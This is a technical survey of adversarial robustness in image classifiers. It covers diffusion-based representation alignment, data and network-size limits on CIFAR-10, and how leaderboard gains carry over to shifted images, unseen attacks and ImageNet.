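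Every record since 2023 has used diffusion models only to generate images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also uses what the model computes internally while it removes noise. To separate a cat from the noise, a diffusion model has to represent the cat's shape, and that information may help a classifier resist small changes to an image.

For each training image, the method adds a small amount of noise to the clean version, passes it through a frozen diffusion model and records the values in one of its middle layers. Call these values $h$. The classifier processes the attacked version and produces a feature $z$, which a small extra network $g$ maps to the same space as $h$. The training loss is

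$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}-1.2\,\cos\angle\big(g(z),\,h\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual TRADES loss. The second part rewards the classifier for representing an attacked image in the same way as the diffusion model represents the clean one. At test time, the diffusion model and $g$ are no longer needed, so predictions cost nothing extra and AutoAttack remains a suitable test.

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was the same EDM model that had produced the generated images. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and compares them with one another:

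| Network | Generated images | AutoAttack without alignment | AutoAttack with alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% | 0.74 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 66.41% | 67.68% | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.72 |

The gain over generated images alone ranged from 0.55 to 1.27 points. Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The gain was larger without generated images, which suggests that the images and the representations supply some of the same information, although this comparison is between different networks. On ImageNet at 4/255, with 4 million generated images, alignment added 2.1 points to one network and 0.7 to another.

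To test whether any network trained on noisy images would work, the researchers replaced the diffusion model with the same kind of encoder, trained to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise. With 1 million generated images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, lower than with no alignment, so learning to generate images seems to matter.

Building the classifier directly on the diffusion model worked less well. Adversarially fine-tuning its encoder gave 55.76% without generated images, about two points below the aligned WRN-34-10, and took 1.35 times as long per epoch. Yagoda and colleagues had earlier proposed training only a small prediction layer on top of a frozen diffusion model. Its robust accuracy fell substantially under an attack that averaged over the classifier's test-time randomness.

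### Is robustness limited by data?

By the main fit, the 2024 record network falls about 26 points short of 100%. The formula attributes 4.4 points to network size, 5.6 to the number of generated images and 6.1 to their quality, leaving 10.2 that would remain without these limits. The refit gives 4.1, 5.7, 5.4 and 11.0. These figures depend on the same uncertain extrapolation as the ceiling, but they help separate several meanings of "limited by data".

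The compute needed for training is the main limit on the number of generated images, since anyone with a generator can make more. At a fixed compute budget, the WRN-82-8 did better than a network three times its size by processing more images.

Network capacity is a separate limit. Gowal and colleagues trained three networks with access to the same 100 million DDPM images, and their ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, 4.9 points below their WRN-28-10 and 7.6 below their WRN-70-16. Data also matters a great deal. The WRN-70-16 architecture scored 57.20% in 2020 with CIFAR-10 alone and 70.69% in 2023 with generated images, though the training recipe also changed.

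The best evidence that generator quality matters on its own comes from running the same EDM model for fewer steps. With seven steps, the images have an FID of 6.79, and the formula puts the ceiling at 75.8% even with unlimited compute, compared with 83.7% for images with an FID of 1.65. However, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* suggests that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help, and points to evidence that they are easier to classify than real photographs.

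None of these experiments varied the number of real photographs. Every generator in the scaling study was trained on the same 50,000, and a network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7%. The alignment results suggest that those 50,000 photographs contain more useful information than the generated images had conveyed, because the same EDM model improved the classifier without any new images.

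The closest test of the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues is the 2023 comparison on TinyImageNet, where a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised robust accuracy by about eight points more than one trained on TinyImageNet alone. The missing experiment for CIFAR-10 would be to train the same generator on, say, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 photographs, then train the same classifier on an equal number of generated images from each version. If robust accuracy were still rising steeply at 50,000 photographs, a shortage of real photographs would be limiting it.

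## 2023 to 2026: whether the gains hold for other attacks and other images

All the CIFAR-10 records come from one kind of test, in which attacks are limited to 8/255, and the networks train at the same limit. A network could therefore climb the leaderboard by improving on this test and still be easily fooled by a colour change or fog.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, examined this with 706 classifiers, 396 of which had trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. They then changed the test in two ways:

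- For shifted images, the limit stays at 8/255 but the pictures change. The test uses four other image sets with the same classes, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog.
- For unseen attacks, the pictures stay the same but the attack changes. Two of the six attacks are close to the usual one, with a limit of 12/255 or an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. ReColor alters colours, and StAdv moves pixels to slightly different positions. PPGD and LPA limit the change by LPIPS, a distance between images that a neural network computes from its internal features.

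The evaluation used MM5, a faster attack whose scores were within 0.16 points of AutoAttack's on average, because AutoAttack was too slow for the 80 runs that each network needed. Robust accuracy for the CIFAR-10 networks fell by an average of 18 points on shifted images and by the same amount under unseen attacks.

### What the leaderboard score predicts

Li and colleagues fitted a straight line between accuracy at 8/255 and accuracy on each new test. The R² of such a line is the share of the variation between networks that it accounts for, from 0 to 1:

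| New test on CIFAR-10 | R² |
|---|---|
| Most shifted image sets | above 0.9 |
| Artistic pictures, noise, fog, contrast | lower |
| 12/255, or an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | above 0.7 |
| ReColor | fairly high |
| PPGD | low |
| LPA and StAdv | near 0 |

The first row is good evidence of real progress. Two of the image sets are new photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10, so the gains should have shrunk there if they had come from repeated tuning on the same 10,000 test images. But the last row shows a limit to that progress, because a higher leaderboard score is almost useless for predicting whether a network will withstand small movements of an image's pixels.

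Even a high R² can hide differences between the best networks. When Li and colleagues removed the weaker networks, the correlation fell considerably for the artistic pictures, fog, noise and several other kinds of damage. A trend can also fail when a new method appears. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives adversarial robustness as an example. Ordinary classifiers have almost no robust accuracy, however accurate they are on clean images, so no trend among them could have predicted the effect of adversarial training.

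### Where networks trained on generated images lie

A network's distance from the fitted line shows whether it does better or worse on a new test than its score at 8/255 predicts. Li and colleagues publish this distance for most of the networks below. For the two trained on EDM images, it follows from the line that the other rows imply:

| Network | Extra images | At 8/255 | Shifted images | Distance from trend | Unseen attacks | Distance from trend |
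|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20, PGD-AT | none | 53.5% | 32.1% | −0.9 | 27.9% | −1.9 |
| WRN-70-16 | none | 57.2% | 35.9% | +0.3 | 29.4% | −2.2 |
| WRN-70-16 | photographs | 66.0% | 42.6% | +0.7 | 34.0% | −1.7 |
| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 66.2% | 42.8% | +0.7 | 33.7% | −2.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 67.3% | 42.3% | −0.5 | 35.2% | −1.1 |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | −0.8 | 35.8% | −2.1 |

Networks trained on generated images lie about as close to the trend as the others. Under unseen attacks, both they and the networks trained without extra images fall slightly below it, so there is no sign that generated images make a network fit the usual attack more narrowly. Collected photographs and DDPM images also give nearly the same results on all three tests.

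The trend is less encouraging, since each extra point of robust accuracy at 8/255 goes with only about 0.7 points on shifted images and 0.5 under unseen attacks. From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rises by 17 points on the standard test, 12 on shifted images and 8 under unseen attacks. If the trend continued to 100% at 8/255, robust accuracy would reach only 66% on shifted images and 52% under unseen attacks.

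Leaderboard gains from larger networks carry over to unseen attacks less well than some other gains do. With EDM images, moving from the WRN-28-10 to the WRN-70-16 adds 3.4 points at 8/255 but only 0.6 under unseen attacks. Similarly, the WRN-106-16 from Rebuffi's team beats their WRN-28-10 by 3.9 points at 8/255 and 2.9 on shifted images, but by only 0.3 under unseen attacks. A larger network seems to learn the attack it trains on more thoroughly, with little benefit against other kinds.

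EDM, the better generator of 2023, helped less on shifted images than the trend predicts. The EDM version of the WRN-70-16 is 4.5 points more accurate at 8/255 than the DDPM version, which should correspond to a gain of about 3.2 points on shifted images, but the actual gain is 1.7. A generator that imitates CIFAR-10 more closely may help most on CIFAR-10, but with only one network of each kind, this is only a possibility.

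One WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the test images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. It ranked 22nd on the standard test and 57th on the new ones. The generated images probably did not cause this, because a ResNet-18 trained by the same method, also on generated images, did not have this problem.

### Hypersphere embedding in third place

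The Tsinghua group's 2020 hypersphere embedding (HE) network ranks 70th at 8/255 but third when Li and colleagues average its scores on shifted images and under unseen attacks. Its accuracy under unseen attacks is 46.2%, more than 16 points above the trend.

The PGD-AT network in the first row of the table has the same architecture as the HE network, and the two score almost the same at 8/255 (53.8% for HE) and on shifted images (32.5%). HE's whole advantage comes from the unseen attacks. Scores on two of these, the 12/255 and ℓ2 attacks, closely follow the standard score, so most of the difference must come from the other four. If the networks tie on those two, HE leads by an average of about 27 points on the other four.

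The narrow range of HE's class scores had already inflated its accuracy under ordinary PGD. Li and colleagues checked MM5 against AutoAttack but took the settings for the other four attacks from earlier papers, and those settings may not suit such small scores. MMA, another method far above the trend, had also lost accuracy under better attacks, and its network was one of two for which Li and colleagues had to replace MM5 with a stronger version.

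They consider these methods promising defences against unseen attacks. They may be right, but given the size of the lead and HE's history, someone should first repeat the four attacks with HE's scores scaled up.

Networks can learn to resist these attacks if they are trained to. A ResNet-50 trained against changes limited by LPIPS had only 28.6% accuracy at 8/255 but averaged 48.4% under the four attacks. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD had 49.4% accuracy at 8/255 but averaged 19.1% under the four attacks. The comparison isn't fair, because two of the four attacks resemble what the ResNet-50 was trained on, but anyone worried about the other attacks would still pick the wrong network by going on the usual score, accuracy at 8/255.

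### The average attack and the worst one

An attacker can choose the method that works best, so an average over attacks may overstate a defence's robustness. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) reported both the average and the worst case for 16 CIFAR-10 defences against 180 attacks (nine kinds at 20 strengths each).

Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so each network's score was its accuracy as a percentage of that of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against the same attack. A defence that keeps 30% accuracy where the ResNet-18 keeps 50% scores 60. The highest average score over all the attacks was 67.8. The highest worst-case score was 3.3, and every defence did worse than random guessing under at least one attack. Attacks that bend the image or move its pixels were generally the hardest to resist.

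Extra images raised the average score. The top network was trained against three norms with additional photographs, and scored 4.2 points higher than the same method without them. A WRN-28-10 from Rebuffi's team, trained against ℓ2 attacks with 1 million generated images, came second. Sixteen defences trained against such different attacks are too few to show a trend like the one in *OODRobustBench*, so Dai and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they trained a ResNet-18 against LPIPS attacks, with and without 1 million DDPM images. The images improved clean accuracy and the average score, but left the worst-case score about the same.

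Larger networks did not help here either. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, including when trained at 8/255. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became easier to fool with elastic attacks, which bend the image. Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 since 2021 came from larger networks and longer training, so these results are a reason to expect smaller gains outside the standard test.

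### Adversarial training on ImageNet

ImageNet images usually enter the network at 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker can change about 150,000 values, 49 times as many as on CIFAR-10, but the usual limit on each change is half as large, at 4/255. Scores on the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

The best of the 56 ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues tested was a Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with 59.8% robust accuracy. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report 62.3% for a Swin-L under AutoAttack, but they used only 1,000 images, so chance alone could move the score by two or three points. About 60% is a fair estimate for the best of these networks. All of them were adversarially trained on ImageNet itself, and networks trained on much larger collections may have scored higher.

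The leading Swin-L comes from a 2023 study by Liu, Dong and colleagues, whose authors include Yinpeng Dong, Xiao Yang, Hang Su and Jun Zhu of the Tsinghua group. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) also calls that work the state of the art. These are some of its networks, as tested by Li and colleagues:

| Network | Weights | Clean | At 4/255 | Shifted images | Unseen attacks |
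|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 70.9% | 43.6% | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 72.8% | 45.9% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 76.7% | 56.0% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 76.2% | 56.3% | 21.5% | 27.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.0% | 58.8% | 23.4% | 30.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 78.9% | 59.8% | 23.6% | 29.9% |

Architecture seems to matter more than anything else in the table, but the training recipes differ too. According to Reznik and colleagues, the ResNet-101 from this family had a shorter training schedule, while the ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. If the ResNet-152 also had the shorter schedule, its 12-point gap to ConvNeXt-B is partly due to training. ViT-B is a better comparison because it had the long schedule and about as many weights as ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. It still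 scored ten points less than either. More than doubling the size of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B added about three points.

Generated images have improved robustness much less on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues found only small gains there in 2021, and those gains shrank with longer training. ImageNet already has more than a million training photographs, so images from a generator trained on them add less that is new.

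It is harder to tell how much large-scale pretraining contributes, because none of these comparisons includes the same network trained with and without it. Pretraining doesn't seem to replace adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many kinds of image classifier and found that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all the models that had not been adversarially trained.

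Robust ImageNet networks are also less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* compared 30 of them with ordinary networks of the same architecture, and the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. Many of the ordinary networks were trained with older recipes, so the gap to a well-trained modern network is probably larger.

Even the best ImageNet networks are not very robust on shifted images. The Swin-L's accuracy under attack falls from 59.8% on the standard test to 23.6% on shifted images. If the trend across networks holds, one with perfect accuracy at 4/255 on the standard test would reach only 43% on shifted images. For fog, a gain of ten points on the standard test adds only about one point.

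One reason may be that adversarial training makes networks rely more on an object's background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints. Without any attack, these networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary networks did. They did not lose a larger share on images that differed from ImageNet in other ways but kept objects in their usual backgrounds.

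Reznik and colleagues tested whether more robust networks draw the line between classes where people do. They took four ImageNet networks whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of networks, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures.

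Each network's labels matched people's on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to divide it from another network. The average had to be about 50%, since the two networks always give different labels and a person can side with only one. The small spread among the four figures is more informative. If robustness at 4/255 brought a network nearer to human judgement, people should have sided with the Swin-L more often than with the ResNet-101, which is 20 points less robust.

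Another 17 robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are strange by design, so these figures don't measure how often the networks would differ from people on ordinary photographs.
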